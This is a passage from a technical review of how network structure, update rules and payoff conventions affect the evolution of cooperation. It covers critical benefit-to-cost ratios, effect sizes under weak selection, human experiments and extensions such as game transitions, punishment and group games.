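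Weak selection avoids the obstacle because the first-order effect depends on how small groups of individuals compare under neutral drift. For the donation game, pairs are enough, and a population of 100 has only 4,950 of them. McAvoy and Allen describe the gain as a reduction from exponential to polynomial complexity. The hardness theorem concerns the worst graphs, so it does not rule out exact answers for rings, stars and other regular arrangements, or good estimates from simulation. But anyone is unlikely to find a formula for (b/c)* that works for every graph at every δ.

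### Experiments with people

People in a network can change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to any of the update rules. According to *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, a report of a 2010 experiment on the spatial prisoner's dilemma, the main reason for testing these rules is that theoretical predictions differ dramatically with the type of network and the way individuals update.

Most of the early experiments found little effect of network structure. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, had groups of 24 people play a public goods game with their neighbours on one of five networks, ranging from separate cliques to a random regular graph. The network made no significant difference to average contributions. They then added artificial players who always contributed everything or nothing. People generally responded to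 what their neighbours gave, but low contributors reduced their neighbours' contributions about as readily as high contributors raised them.

In 2012 Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues reported a much larger experiment, in which 1,229 people played a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice or on a network with highly connected hubs. Cooperation reached the same level on both, similar to that in unstructured groups. Players were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had done so in the previous round, and they ignored their neighbours' payoffs. If payoffs do not guide imitation, the step through which b and c enter the critical ratio is missing.

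Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, examined individual decisions in an experiment with 400 people. Fifteen groups played a prisoner's dilemma on a fixed square lattice, and in ten others the neighbours changed after every interaction. People changed strategy in much the same way in both conditions. In simulations based on this behaviour, the lattice did not promote cooperation. Traulsen and colleagues had found in 2010 that people on a lattice switch strategies spontaneously more often than many models assume. Frequent switching acts like a high mutation rate, so neither strategy takes over permanently.

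Group size, which was 16, may also have mattered. For 16 individuals with four neighbours each, the exact critical ratio is 7 under death-birth updating and about 14 under imitation, well above the large-population values of 4 and 6. Small lattices are therefore poorly suited to detecting the effect unless the benefit of cooperation is much larger than its cost.

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak, Fowler and Christakis varied the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, and the number of neighbours, k. Cooperation stayed high and stable when b/c was greater than k. It declined when b/c was k or less, and also when they reshuffled the players between rounds. They argued that earlier experiments had missed the effect because b/c had not been greater than k.

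That result is the best evidence that the rule has some predictive value for human behaviour, but it does not confirm the process from which theorists derived the rule. The experiment began with many cooperators instead of one, and nobody took over a vacant site. A fixed network also lets people reward and punish the same neighbours repeatedly. Such reciprocity is easier with two neighbours than with six, yields more when the benefit is large, and breaks down when the players are reshuffled. It could therefore produce the same pattern even if nobody imitated successful neighbours.

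Later experiments also cast doubt on clustering as the explanation. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, let people move around a partly empty grid while playing a prisoner's dilemma. Mobility had no noticeable effect on the level of cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, because those at the edge stopped cooperating once defectors exploited them. In the models, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster keeps cooperating until it is replaced or copies someone else, which gives the cluster time to grow.

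## When a lower ratio does not mean a larger boost to cooperation, 2021

Even where weak selection makes the critical ratio exact, it does not measure how much selection helps a cooperator. The first-order effect, bB − cC, depends on the sizes of both coefficients, but the critical ratio depends only on their quotient. If B and C are ten times as large in one population as in another, the two populations have the same critical ratio, but selection changes a cooperator's chances ten times as much in the first.

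In 2021 McAvoy and Allen used this fact to question ranking population structures by their critical ratios. They accept that the ratios put structures in an unambiguous order, as Peña and colleagues had argued, but deny that this order always shows which structure is better for the evolution of cooperation. The critical ratio determines when selection favours cooperators, but how much it favours them depends on the size of the first-order effect, which researchers have studied far less than its sign.

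McAvoy and Allen compare two irregular networks of 50 individuals under death-birth updating, with a cooperator introduced at a random site. Payoffs accumulate, so a cooperator pays the cost once for each neighbour. B and C still come from disagreement times, but each time is now weighted by the number of links of the individual whose payoff it affects. At b = 10 and c = 1, the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds both networks' critical ratios. Yet the network with the higher critical ratio has the larger first-order effect, and McAvoy and Allen call it unequivocally better for cooperation at these payoffs.

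### Where two networks change places

When B is positive, the first-order effect can also be written as

B × [b − c(b/c)*]

This is a straight line when plotted against b. It crosses zero at the critical ratio (taking c = 1) and rises with slope B. A line that crosses zero at a larger b can still rise more steeply and overtake one that crosses earlier.

Two networks have the same effect when bB₁ − cC₁ = bB₂ − cC₂, which gives

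b/c = (C₁ − C₂)/(B₁ − B₂)

Suppose network 1 has the lower critical ratio, R₁, and network 2 the higher one, R₂. Replacing each C by B times the ratio turns the crossing point into

b/c = R₂ + (R₂ − R₁) × B₁/(B₂ − B₁)

If B₂ is larger than B₁, the lines cross at a value of b/c above both thresholds. Network 1's line is higher until b/c reaches that value, and network 2's is higher beyond it. If B₁ is at least as large as B₂, network 1's line is higher wherever selection favours cooperation on either network.

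Two networks of 22 individuals show the reversal in numbers. One consists of two stars with ten leaves each and a link between their hubs. The other is a regular graph in which everyone has three neighbours. Solving the coalescence equations for the joined stars gives t₁ = 5.07, t₂ = 4.07 and t₃ = 6.59, whereas the regular graph has t₁ = 21, t₂ = 20 and t₃ = 26.33. Under death-birth updating, the coefficients are:

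| Network | Payoffs | B | C | Critical ratio | Effect at b = 10, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined stars | Averaged | 0.035 | 0.092 | 2.67 | 0.25 |
| Regular graph | Averaged | 0.121 | 0.455 | 3.75 | 0.76 |
| Joined stars | Accumulated | 0.201 | 0.325 | 1.62 | 1.68 |
| Regular graph | Accumulated | 0.364 | 1.364 | 3.75 | 2.27 |

The joined stars have the lower critical ratio under both payoff conventions, but the regular graph gives cooperators the larger boost at b = 10. The regular graph's boost overtakes that of the joined stars at a b/c of about 4.2 with averaged payoffs and 6.4 with accumulated payoffs.

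Selection has little opportunity to act for or against cooperators on the joined stars because disagreement times there are short. Payoffs can affect a contest for a vacant site only while the competitors hold different strategies. On the joined stars, competitors two steps apart do so for about 4 time steps on average, compared with 20 on the regular graph, because most lineages in a star soon trace back to the same hub. Short disagreement times reduce both B and C, and the reduction they share cancels in the critical ratio.

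The gap widens in larger populations. As the stars grow, t₂ approaches 5 and t₃ − t₁ approaches 2, so with averaged payoffs the effect is about (b − 2.5c)/N, which approaches zero as N increases. On a large regular graph where each individual has three neighbours, the effect approaches b/6 − c/2. With 1,002 individuals, b = 10 and c = 1, the effect is about 0.007 on the joined stars and 1.16 on the regular graph, even though the joined stars have the lower critical ratio.

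C also has a meaning outside the donation game. With averaged payoffs and b = 0, a cooperator is simply a mutant with a fixed disadvantage. For a mutant of constant fecundity r among residents of fecundity 1, *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* (2020) gives the fixation probability near r = 1 as

ρ ≈ 1/N + (r − 1) × (N_eff − 2)/(2N)

Here N_eff is an effective population size. Since C = t₂/(2N), N_eff equals t₂ + 2. It is 22 on the regular graph and about 6 on the joined stars, so selection acts on a fixed disadvantage only a fifth as strongly on the joined stars.

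Researchers who study such mutants classify graphs by the size of the effect. In *Fixation probabilities in graph-structured populations under weak selection*, Allen, Sample and colleagues (2021) describe a graph as amplifying selection if it makes beneficial mutations more likely to fix and harmful ones less likely. McAvoy and Allen similarly propose considering the size of the effect when studying cooperation.

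### Why regular graphs of equal size agree

This reversal cannot happen between regular graphs of the same size. Under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs, C is (N − 2)/(2N) for any number of neighbours, so the lines for these graphs all start from the same point at b = 0. A lower positive critical ratio therefore requires a larger B, which also means a larger effect at every positive b.

Accumulating payoffs multiplies both coefficients by k, so C now rises with the number of neighbours. B becomes (N − 2k)/(2N), which falls as k rises. The graph with fewer neighbours has the larger B and the smaller C, so again the lines do not cross at any positive b/c.

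This guarantee holds only when the update rule is the same on both graphs. For graphs of 100 individuals, Chen's formulas for accumulated payoffs give a first-order effect of 0.36b − 2.36c for imitation with four neighbours each and 0.44b − 2.94c for death-birth updating with six. Imitation has the lower critical ratio, 6.56 against 6.68, but death-birth updating has the larger effect when b/c is above 7.25. So when models differ in both graph and update rule, the one with the lower critical ratio can have the smaller effect, even if the graphs are regular and the same size.

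### Populations of different sizes

A further complication arises when the populations differ in size, because their neutral fixation probabilities differ too. A ring of ten and a regular graph of 100 with four neighbours each compare as follows under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs:

| | Ring of 10 | Graph of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.15 | 0.115 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Critical ratio | 2.67 | 4.26 |
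| Effect at b = 10, c = 1 | 1.1 | 0.66 |
| Effect divided by 1/N | 11 | 66 |

With δ = 0.001, selection raises a cooperator's fixation probability from 0.1 to about 0.1011 on the ring, and from 0.01 to about 0.01066 on the larger graph. The absolute increase is larger on the ring, but the increase relative to the neutral value is 1.1% on the ring and 6.6% on the larger graph.

The ring's absolute effect is higher at every positive b/c, because the ring has the larger B and the smaller C. Dividing the effect by 1/N multiplies both coefficients by N, which gives 1.5b − 4c for the ring and 11.5b − 49c for the larger graph. These relative effects are equal at b/c = 4.5, barely above the larger graph's critical ratio, and the larger graph's is higher at every greater b/c.

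Which measure is appropriate depends on the question. The absolute effect is the change in one cooperator's chance of taking over. The relative effect matters for the long run, when rare mutations keep introducing both types. To first order, the fraction of time that the population then spends with everyone cooperating, ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D), is

1/2 + δN(bB − cC)/2

At δ = 0.001, the long-run share of cooperation is 50.6% for the ring and 53.3% for the larger graph. A cooperator has a much smaller chance of success on the larger graph, but so does a defector, and the long-run share depends on how their chances compare.

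### The case for the ratio

These reversals also show why the critical ratio remains useful. Its value does not depend on the scale of selection, whereas effect sizes can be compared only when both models use the same scale.

If δ is 0.001 on the ring and 0.002 on the graph of 100, the increases in fixation probability become 0.0011 and 0.00132, so the larger graph has the larger increase even in absolute terms, though neither network has changed. Doubling both b and c on the larger graph would have the same result. The function that turns payoffs into fecundity also affects the size of the increase. Adding payoffs to a baseline of 2 instead of 1 halves every first-order effect. Chowdhury notes that such a change rescales the response to weak selection without moving the threshold.

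Changing the payoff convention can reverse the order of the two effects without changing either critical ratio. Accumulated payoffs double the effect on the ring and quadruple it on the graph where each node has four neighbours. At b = 10 and c = 1, the effects are 2.2 and 2.64, so the larger graph also has the greater absolute effect. With accumulated payoffs, its effect is greater whenever b/c is above 7.25.

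This reversal has a biological interpretation. With averaged payoffs, every cooperator loses the same amount of fecundity, δc, however many neighbours it has. With accumulated payoffs, it loses δc for each neighbour, so cooperators on the larger graph lose twice as much and also receive more help. Averaging suits a behaviour with a fixed total cost, such as releasing a set amount of a useful substance, while accumulation suits help given separately to each partner. Researchers comparing effect sizes have to decide whether the total cost or the cost per neighbour is the same in both populations.

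Comparing effect sizes therefore requires a common δ, a common payoff convention, and either equal population sizes or a reason for choosing the absolute or the relative measure. When two models come from papers with different conventions, the ratio may be the only fair comparison available. In McAvoy and Allen's example, however, both networks have 50 individuals and the same update rule, payoff convention and selection intensity, so the ambiguity of scale cannot explain their result.

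On an irregular network, the payoff convention also changes the critical ratio. For the joined stars, the ratio falls from 2.67 to 1.62 when payoffs accumulate.

### What "promotes cooperation more" can mean

For two networks with positive critical ratios, and with effects measured on a common scale, the claim that network 1 promotes cooperation more than network 2 has at least three meanings:

| Meaning | Condition |
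|---|---|
| Lower threshold | C₁/B₁ < C₂/B₂ |
| Larger effect at a given b and c | bB₁ − cC₁ > bB₂ − cC₂ |
| Larger effect at every positive b/c | B₁ ≥ B₂ and C₁ ≤ C₂, and the networks differ in at least one of the two |

If network 1 boosts cooperation more than network 2 at every b/c, it also has a lower critical ratio, because selection on network 1 already favours cooperators at the ratio where selection on network 2 is neutral towards them.

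A lower threshold on network 1 guarantees a larger effect there only when b/c lies between the two thresholds, because selection then favours cooperation on network 1 and opposes it on network 2. Network 1 keeps the larger effect at all higher values of b/c only if B₁ is at least B₂. The joined stars do not meet this condition when compared with the regular graph of 22, but the ring of ten meets it when compared with the graph of 100 if one measures absolute effects with averaged payoffs. When C is the same for both networks, as on regular graphs of equal size with averaged payoffs, all three meanings coincide.

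A larger effect at one particular b/c does not establish a lower threshold, unless selection favours cooperation on one network and opposes it on the other. Nor does it show that selection favours cooperation at all. At b = 2 and c = 1, with averaged payoffs, selection opposes cooperation on both networks of 22 individuals. The joined stars do better only because selection reduces a cooperator's fixation probability nine times as much on the regular graph.

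Population structures with the same critical ratio can also differ in how much they affect cooperation. For this reason, *The resource cost of cooperative invasion* (Chowdhury, 2026) keeps the benefit and cost coefficients separate. One of its examples is a row of six individuals under birth-death updating, with links of very unequal strength that bring the critical ratio close to 1. The ratio can be close to 1 whether the second and fourth links are equal or one is three times as strong as the other, but the unequal arrangement reduces the benefit coefficient by a quarter.

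Peña and colleagues use the first meaning when they call one structure a "stronger promoter of cooperation" in two-player games. A stronger promoter in this sense can still have a smaller effect on cooperation in some of those games.

Later papers still describe thresholds in terms of strength. *Cooperation and the social brain hypothesis in primate social networks* (2023) uses the critical ratio to study how network structure determines "whether and how much" selection favours cooperation. *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference* (2026) equates a smaller positive ratio with stronger promotion of cooperation. Their rankings are sound if "stronger" means that a lower benefit is enough. A claim about the size of the boost would also need B or C.

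Reporting the size of the boost to cooperation would often take little extra work, because papers such as *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* already derive the benefit and cost terms separately. These two terms are enough to calculate the first-order effect at any b and c, and the crossing point for any two networks on a common scale.

### How long fixation takes

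None of these meanings includes time. Suppose a modeller changes a process so that nothing happens in nine steps out of ten, and the tenth step follows the old rule. The fixation probabilities, B, C and the critical ratio all stay the same, but a takeover now lasts ten times as long on average.

Differences in speed can also come from the way individuals reproduce. *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs* (Alcalde Cuesta, Guerberoff and Lozano Rojo, 2026) compares two models for mutants of constant fecundity. In the Moran process, a reproducing mutant replaces one neighbour. In the alternative, it replaces all its neighbours at once with probability p and otherwise replaces none. If p is 1/99, a mutant with no advantage in a population of 100 where everyone neighbours everyone else has a fixation probability of 1/100 in both models. According to the paper's formulas,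 a successful takeover lasts 9,801 steps on average in the Moran process and 99 in the alternative.

Chowdhury finds a similar separation in the donation game on the row of six. Many choices of link strengths lower the critical ratio to 1 + ε, where ε is small. With the smallest contrast between the strongest and weakest links that achieves this, a neutral mutant lineage takes about 12/ε reproduction attempts on average to die out or take over. Increasing the contrast can reduce this time towards 6/ε at the same critical ratio. For a critical ratio of 1.01, the average falls from about 1,200 attempts towards 600.

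The best network also depends on how much simulated time is available for measuring the advantage of cooperators. A larger effect takes fewer runs to distinguish from chance, but each run may take longer. Chowdhury finds that the most efficient network for this purpose has a slightly smaller effect but shorter runs, and that it differs from both the network with the least contrast and the fastest one.

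## Comparing models that change the payoffs or the game, 2019–2026

Two critical ratios are comparable only if b and c mean the same thing in both models. On irregular networks their meanings may differ even when both models use the donation game, because the modeller has to decide whether a cooperator with many neighbours incurs a higher total cost than one with few. Other researchers add punishment, a second benefit or a new measure of success to the game, and treat a fall in (b/c)* as evidence that the addition helps cooperation.

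### Who pays and who receives

In *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2020), McAvoy, Allen and Nowak compared goods that cooperators divide among their neighbours, such as donated blood, with goods that every neighbour can enjoy in full, such as free software. They also distinguished costs that rise with the number of recipients from costs that do not.

Let x_i be 1 if individual i cooperates and 0 if it defects, let k_i be its number of neighbours, and let each sum run over those neighbours, j. The payoff of individual i under their three main schemes is then:

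- Proportional benefit and cost: b Σ x_j − c k_i x_i
- Fixed benefit and cost: b Σ (x_j / k_j) − c x_i
- Proportional benefit, fixed cost: b Σ x_j − c x_i

The first is the accumulated payoff used in earlier sections. The averaged payoff, (b/k_i) Σ x_j − c x_i, differs from all three schemes. It divides the benefit by the receiver's number of neighbours, whereas the fixed-benefit scheme divides it by the giver's.

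On a star with ten leaves, a cooperating leaf pays c under every scheme, but the hub's position varies:

| Scheme | Hub pays | Hub gives each leaf | Each leaf gives hub | Hub's payoff if all cooperate | Leaf's payoff if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional benefit and cost | 10c | b | b | 10b − 10c | b − c |
| Fixed benefit and cost | c | b/10 | b | 10b − c | b/10 − c |
| Proportional benefit, fixed cost | c | b | b | 10b − c | b − c |
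| Averaged payoffs | c | b | b/10 | b − c | b − c |

McAvoy and colleagues derived a condition for ρ_C > ρ_D that accepts any pattern of benefits and costs. Like the 2017 formula, it uses coalescence times. For this star, and for the two joined stars with ten leaves each from the previous section, it gives these critical ratios:

| Scheme | Star, pairwise comparison | Joined stars, death-birth |
|---|---|---|
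| Averaged payoffs | −2.64 | 2.67 |
| Proportional benefit and cost | 7.78 | 1.62 |
| Fixed benefit and cost | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Proportional benefit, fixed cost | 1.41 | 0.46 |

On the star, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation when payoffs are averaged, but a benefit of eight times the cost is enough when they are accumulated. With accumulated payoffs, a hub that collects b from each cooperating leaf earns far more than any leaf, so the leaves tend to copy it. Averaging removes that advantage.

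The sign of the critical ratio depends only on how cooperators distribute benefits. Changing the cost scheme alters C but not B, so the two schemes with proportional benefits always have ratios of the same sign. McAvoy and colleagues also proved that when both benefit and cost are proportional, the ratio never lies between 0 and 1 under pairwise comparison, death-birth or imitation updating, although it can when the cost is fixed.

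A ratio below 1 under the fixed scheme means that selection can favour a behaviour that lowers the population's total payoff. On the joined stars with b = 0.5 and c = 1, when everyone cooperates, each hub gains about 4 and each leaf loses about 0.95, for a total loss of 11. McAvoy and colleagues explain how this can happen on a star under pairwise comparison. Once slightly more than c/b leaves cooperate, a cooperating hub earns more than anyone else, and cooperation spreads from it. A lone defector among cooperators almost never displaces the hub, because the hub's payoff is so large. On a star of 500 with b = 0.1 and c = 1, the hub earns 48.9 when everyone cooperates and each leaf loses about 1. Yet if mutation is rare, everyone cooperates about 64% of the time at the most favourable selection intensity.

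The two values of 0.46 for the joined stars are not equivalent either. Under the fixed scheme, b is the total that a cooperator gives, but under the scheme with proportional benefits, b is the amount it gives per neighbour. Individuals on this network have 1.9 neighbours on average, so total benefits at the threshold are 0.46 times total costs under the fixed scheme and 0.88 times under the proportional one.

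McAvoy and colleagues found similar shifts in a real network of 379 scientists linked by co-authorship. Under imitation updating, the critical ratio was 7.21 with proportional benefits and costs, 2.57 with both fixed, and 0.85 with proportional benefits and a fixed cost. At the threshold of 2.57, 75 of the scientists would be better off if nobody cooperated. Someone whose only co-author divides a benefit among 34 people receives b/34, so McAvoy and colleagues calculate that b/c must reach 34 before cooperation leaves everyone better off.

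No scheme is always the easiest for cooperation. The karate club, a friendship network that later split into two factions, has these ratios under pairwise comparison:

| Scheme | Whole club | One faction | Other faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional benefit and cost | 29.0 | 126.5 | no positive ratio |
| Fixed benefit and cost | 4.04 | 4.32 | 5.09 |
| Proportional benefit, fixed cost | 3.59 | 19.0 | no positive ratio |

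In 2026 McAvoy used death-birth updating and the relative benchmark to calculate the ratios for all three schemes on the email network and the eight Facebook networks mentioned earlier, whose members have 39 to 83 friends on average. Coalescence times do not depend on the scheme, so they need to be calculated only once per network. The ratio does depend on the scheme, but the email network had a higher ratio than its rearranged versions under all three.

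### Games with two benefits

In some models, cooperation also changes the game. In the main version studied by Zhang and colleagues, two individuals who both cooperate move to a game with benefit b₁, and any other outcome takes them to a poorer game with benefit b₂. The authors approximate this process by one game with constant payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a cooperator | b₁ − c | −c |
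| Payoff to a defector | b₂ | 0 |

The baseline is the donation game with a single benefit and the same network, death-birth updating, averaged payoffs and cost. The main benchmark is ρ_C > 1/N. On a scale-free network with c = 1, a difference of 1 between the two benefits lowers the critical value of b₁ from 9.92 to 6.84. Selection therefore favours cooperation when b₁ = 7 and b₂ = 6, although it would oppose cooperation in either game alone.

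This reduction occurs because a defector receives b₂ instead of b₁ from a cooperator, which lowers the gain from defecting against a cooperator to c − (b₁ − b₂). If b₁ − b₂ exceeds c, defecting against a cooperator yields less than cooperating, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

The advantage of defecting now depends on what the partner does, so the neutral and relative benchmarks no longer agree. For large regular graphs under death-birth updating, the general-game conditions of Ohtsuki and colleagues become:

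- neutral benchmark: b₁/c > k − [(k² − k + 1)/(3k)] × (b₁ − b₂)/c
- relative benchmark: b₁/c > k − [(k − 1)/2] × (b₁ − b₂)/c

The formulas of Zhang and colleagues extend both tests to irregular networks. When b₁ − b₂ equals c, the critical values of b₁/c in large populations are:

| Network | One benefit | Two benefits, neutral benchmark | Two benefits, relative benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular graph, k = 4 | 4 | 2.92 | 2.5 |
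| Ceiling fan | 8 | 5.59 | 4.5 |
| Two stars joined at their hubs | 2.5 | 1.92 | 1.75 |

A study that uses the relative benchmark would report a larger improvement on each of these networks from exactly the same mechanism.

Under pairwise comparison, the threshold falls on the difference between the benefits. The structure coefficient of a large regular graph is then close to 1, so the relative condition is R + S > T + P, or b₁ − 2c > b₂, which gives

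(b₁ − b₂)/c > 2

Only the difference between the two benefits matters. When discussing a 2019 study of game transitions, McAvoy and colleagues noted that a difference this large means the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. This 2 is not directly comparable with the k of death-birth updating, because it refers to a difference between two benefits, while k refers to the size of a single benefit.

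The rule also needs b₂ to be much smaller than the population size times c. With N individuals the exact condition is

(b₁ − b₂)/c > [2(N − 1) + 2b₂/c]/(N − 2)

For N = 100 and c = 1, the critical difference rises from 2.06 when b₂ = 2 to 4.06 when b₂ = 100. Zhang and colleagues' own calculation shows the same rise, to around 4.

On a complete graph the two-benefit model has a less obvious trap. Under the neutral benchmark, Zhang and colleagues give the critical value as

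(b₁/c)* = −(N − 1) + [(N + 1)/3] × (b₁ − b₂)/c

They conclude that a difference between b₁ and b₂ above 3c lets cooperation succeed by making the critical value positive. Cooperation can succeed then, but only if b₁ is below that value. For a fixed difference, raising b₁ also raises b₂, and on a complete graph the two increases together hurt cooperators. With N = 100, c = 1 and a difference of 4, the critical value is 35.7, so selection favours cooperation at b₁ = 10 and opposes it at b₁ = 50. Widening the difference to 5 raises the critical value to 69.3, so a higher critical value is better for cooperation here.

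The same transitions can hinder cooperation in other games. In the snowdrift game that Zhang and colleagues use, either player can produce a benefit for both, and two cooperators share the cost. Adding the poorer game raises the critical value on a large ceiling fan from 1.13 to 1.52 under the neutral benchmark but has no effect under the relative benchmark. The benefit b₂ goes both to a lone cooperator and to the defector it meets. The relative benchmark weights these two payoffs equally, so b₂ cancels, but the neutral benchmark gives more weight to the lone cooperator, whose payoff falls when b₂ falls.

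### Punishment, risk and social comparison

*Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference* starts from the donation game under death-birth updating and the neutral benchmark, and adds punishment and an attitude to risk. With probability p, a defector loses a share of its payoff equal to B times the fraction of its neighbours who cooperate. (This B is a number between 0 and 1, not the benefit coefficient.) Cooperators lose an extra cpQ, where Q sets how much punishing reduces their payoff. The attitude to risk, A, runs from −1 for complete aversion to 1 for complete risk-seeking. It determines how heavily an individual choosing whom to copy weighs a possible punishment when judging a defector's payoff.

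The study's formula for the star makes it possible to separate the two. With B = 0.2 and p = 0.5, a large star has these critical ratios:

| Model | Critical ratio |
|---|---|
| No punishment | infinite |
| Free punishment, risk-neutral hub | 30 |
| Free punishment, fully risk-averse hub | 15 |
| Free punishment, fully risk-seeking hub | infinite |
| Punishment with Q = 1, risk-neutral hub | 45 |

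Punishment alone lowers the critical ratio from infinity to 30 by changing the incentives. Risk aversion then halves the ratio to 15 because it affects how players learn. When the probability of punishment p is at most 0.5, risk attitude A enters the formula only through p(1 − A), so a fully risk-averse hub responds to a 50% chance of punishment as if it were certain. The leaves' attitudes do not matter because a leaf can copy only the hub.

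The same study tests risk preference more cleanly by comparing models that both include punishment. On scale-free and small-world networks, the average risk attitude stays neutral and only its distribution changes. The critical ratio falls when well-connected individuals are risk-averse and rises when they are risk-seeking. Since punishment is the same in both cases, this difference comes from learning and from where risk-averse individuals are in the network.

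In *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, fecundity depends on an individual's own payoff plus λ times the average payoff of its neighbours. The baseline is λ = 0 with the same network and death-birth updating. The study sometimes defines the threshold as the point where ρ_C equals 1/N and sometimes as the point where ρ_C equals ρ_D. The two points coincide because payoffs remain simple sums over individual strategies.

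If everyone has the same λ, the critical ratio is

(b/c)* = [t₂ + λ(t₃ − t₁)] / [t₃ − t₁ + λ(t₄ − t₂)]

On a regular graph without triangles, t₄ − t₂ equals t₃ − t₁. Writing R₀ for the ratio without social comparison, the formula reduces to (R₀ + λ)/(1 + λ). For 50 individuals with four neighbours each, R₀ is 4.57, and the ratio varies as follows:

| λ | Critical ratio | Selection favours cooperation if b/c is |
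|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.60 | above 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.38 | above 3.38 |
| 0 | 4.57 | above 4.57 |
| −0.5 | 8.14 | above 8.14 |
| −5 | 0.11 | below 0.11 |

The lowest value in the table is for the population with λ = −5, where almost any useful help fails. Individuals there gain from having poor neighbours, and both B and C have changed sign.

A positive λ mainly changes what selection favors, because a cooperator's fecundity then includes part of the benefit it gives away. Similarly, a helper's payoff in Nowak's kin-selection game includes a share of its relative's payoff. The network and the method of choosing a parent stay the same.

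The study also searches for the individual λ values that minimize the ratio. On its regular graph of 50 individuals, this lowers the ratio from 4.57 to 0. Individuals then weigh their neighbours' average payoff a mean of about 50 times as heavily as their own, with a standard deviation of more than 340. A ratio of 0 means that the cost has no first-order effect, which helps cooperators only if B is positive. Changing the definition of success can therefore remove the threshold, but these weights are not based on measurements of how people compare themselves with others.

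### Group games and the critical multiplication factor

In a public goods game, each cooperator contributes c, the group multiplies the total by r, and all members share the result equally. The threshold is then a critical multiplication factor, r*.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, keep the groups fixed and vary how individuals learn. Each individual belongs to k groups of m members. To update its strategy, it samples s of its groups, consults q members of each, and copies one of them with a probability proportional to fecundity. The benchmark is whether a given number of cooperators is more likely to take over than the same number of defectors.

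The update rule affects the outcome only through what Lin and colleagues call information diversity, the probability that two of the consulted individuals come from different groups:

D = (sq − q)/(sq − 1)

The critical factor falls as D rises. It cannot stand beside a benefit-to-cost ratio without conversion, because contributors get part of their own contribution back. A contributor's net cost is c(1 − r/m), and the other members together receive c(m − 1)r/m, so the equivalent ratio is (m − 1)r/(m − r). For individuals in six groups of four, the results are:

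| Groups sampled | Members consulted in each | D | r* | Equivalent b/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 4 | infinite |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 3.55 | 23.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 3.47 | 19.8 |
| 2 or more | 1 | 1 | 3.37 | 16 |

From top to bottom, r* falls by only 16%, but the equivalent ratio drops from infinity to 16. At r = 4, contributors get back exactly what they put in, so a rule with D = 0 favours cooperation only when there is no longer a dilemma. For groups of two, the equivalent ratio at D = 1 is k, which recovers the condition b/c > k.

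Because the groups and payoffs are the same in every row, this reduction is due to learning. Lin and colleagues also proved that, on any network where all individuals belong to the same number of equal-sized groups, a rule with higher D favours cooperation in every multiplayer dilemma where a rule with lower D does, and in some others. This result applies the containment order of Peña and colleagues to update rules instead of population structures.

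The choice of rule can change whether a network has a higher or lower critical value than an unstructured population. In a snowdrift game for groups of four, some networks have a higher value when D is low and a lower one when D is high.

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, calculate approximate thresholds for pairwise and group games on the same networks, with averaged payoffs, death-birth updating and the neutral benchmark. They keep the same links but make each link's weight inversely proportional to the product of the numbers of neighbours of the two nodes it connects. This weakens ties between hubs and can substantially lower both critical b/c and critical r. The reduction comes from network structure, though the weights affect both who interacts and who copies whom.

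The size of the improvement still depends on whether it is measured in r or in the equivalent benefit-to-cost ratio. In their public goods game, each individual hosts a group consisting of itself and its neighbours. With four neighbours each, a contributor recovers r/5 of its contribution, and the equivalent benefit-to-cost ratio is 4r/(5 − r). Lowering r from 4 to 3 reduces this ratio from 16 to 6, while lowering r from 3 to 2 reduces it from 6 to about 2.7.

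### What a fair comparison requires

A fall in the critical ratio isolates a mechanism only if the two models differ in that mechanism alone. When a model changes several things, researchers need the intermediate cases as well. For game transitions with b₁ − b₂ = c, death-birth updating and the relative benchmark, the critical values of b₁/c in large populations are:

| | One benefit | Two benefits |
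|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | none | none |
| Regular graph, k = 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

At this difference, the second benefit has no effect without the network, so the fall in the critical ratio from 4 to 2.5 is a joint effect. Comparing an ordinary well-mixed population with a network that has game transitions would wrongly attribute to the transitions an effect that the network produces by itself.

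The thresholds must also measure the same quantity. For social goods, this requires stating whether b is the total benefit or the benefit per neighbour, and who bears the cost. For group games, it requires subtracting the contributor's own return. If the payoffs no longer reduce to one benefit and one cost, comparing full payoff tables is safer than comparing any single ratio, because the tables show whether each game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

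Comparing the critical ratios of two models requires the same benchmark for both, unless the payoffs are simple sums over individual strategies. It also requires stating whether selection favours cooperation above or below each ratio. An optimization that searches for the smallest positive critical ratio should exclude cases where the ratio is an upper bound, meaning that selection favours cooperation below it.

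Finally, individuals' payoffs should include the costs of whatever the mechanism requires. Punishment has no cost in the risk-preference study's main examples, and setting Q to 1 raises every finite threshold in its star model by half when p = 0.5. The social-comparison study omits the costs of monitoring neighbours and processing the information, so its authors caution that a lower threshold need not mean higher welfare.

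## Birth-death updating reconsidered, 2019–2026

Ohtsuki and colleagues reported in 2006 that birth-death updating never favours cooperation in the donation game, and later authors often repeated this as a general fact. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, wrote that when selection is weak, cooperation may thrive under death-birth updating but not under birth-death updating. *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs* (2023) draws the same contrast.

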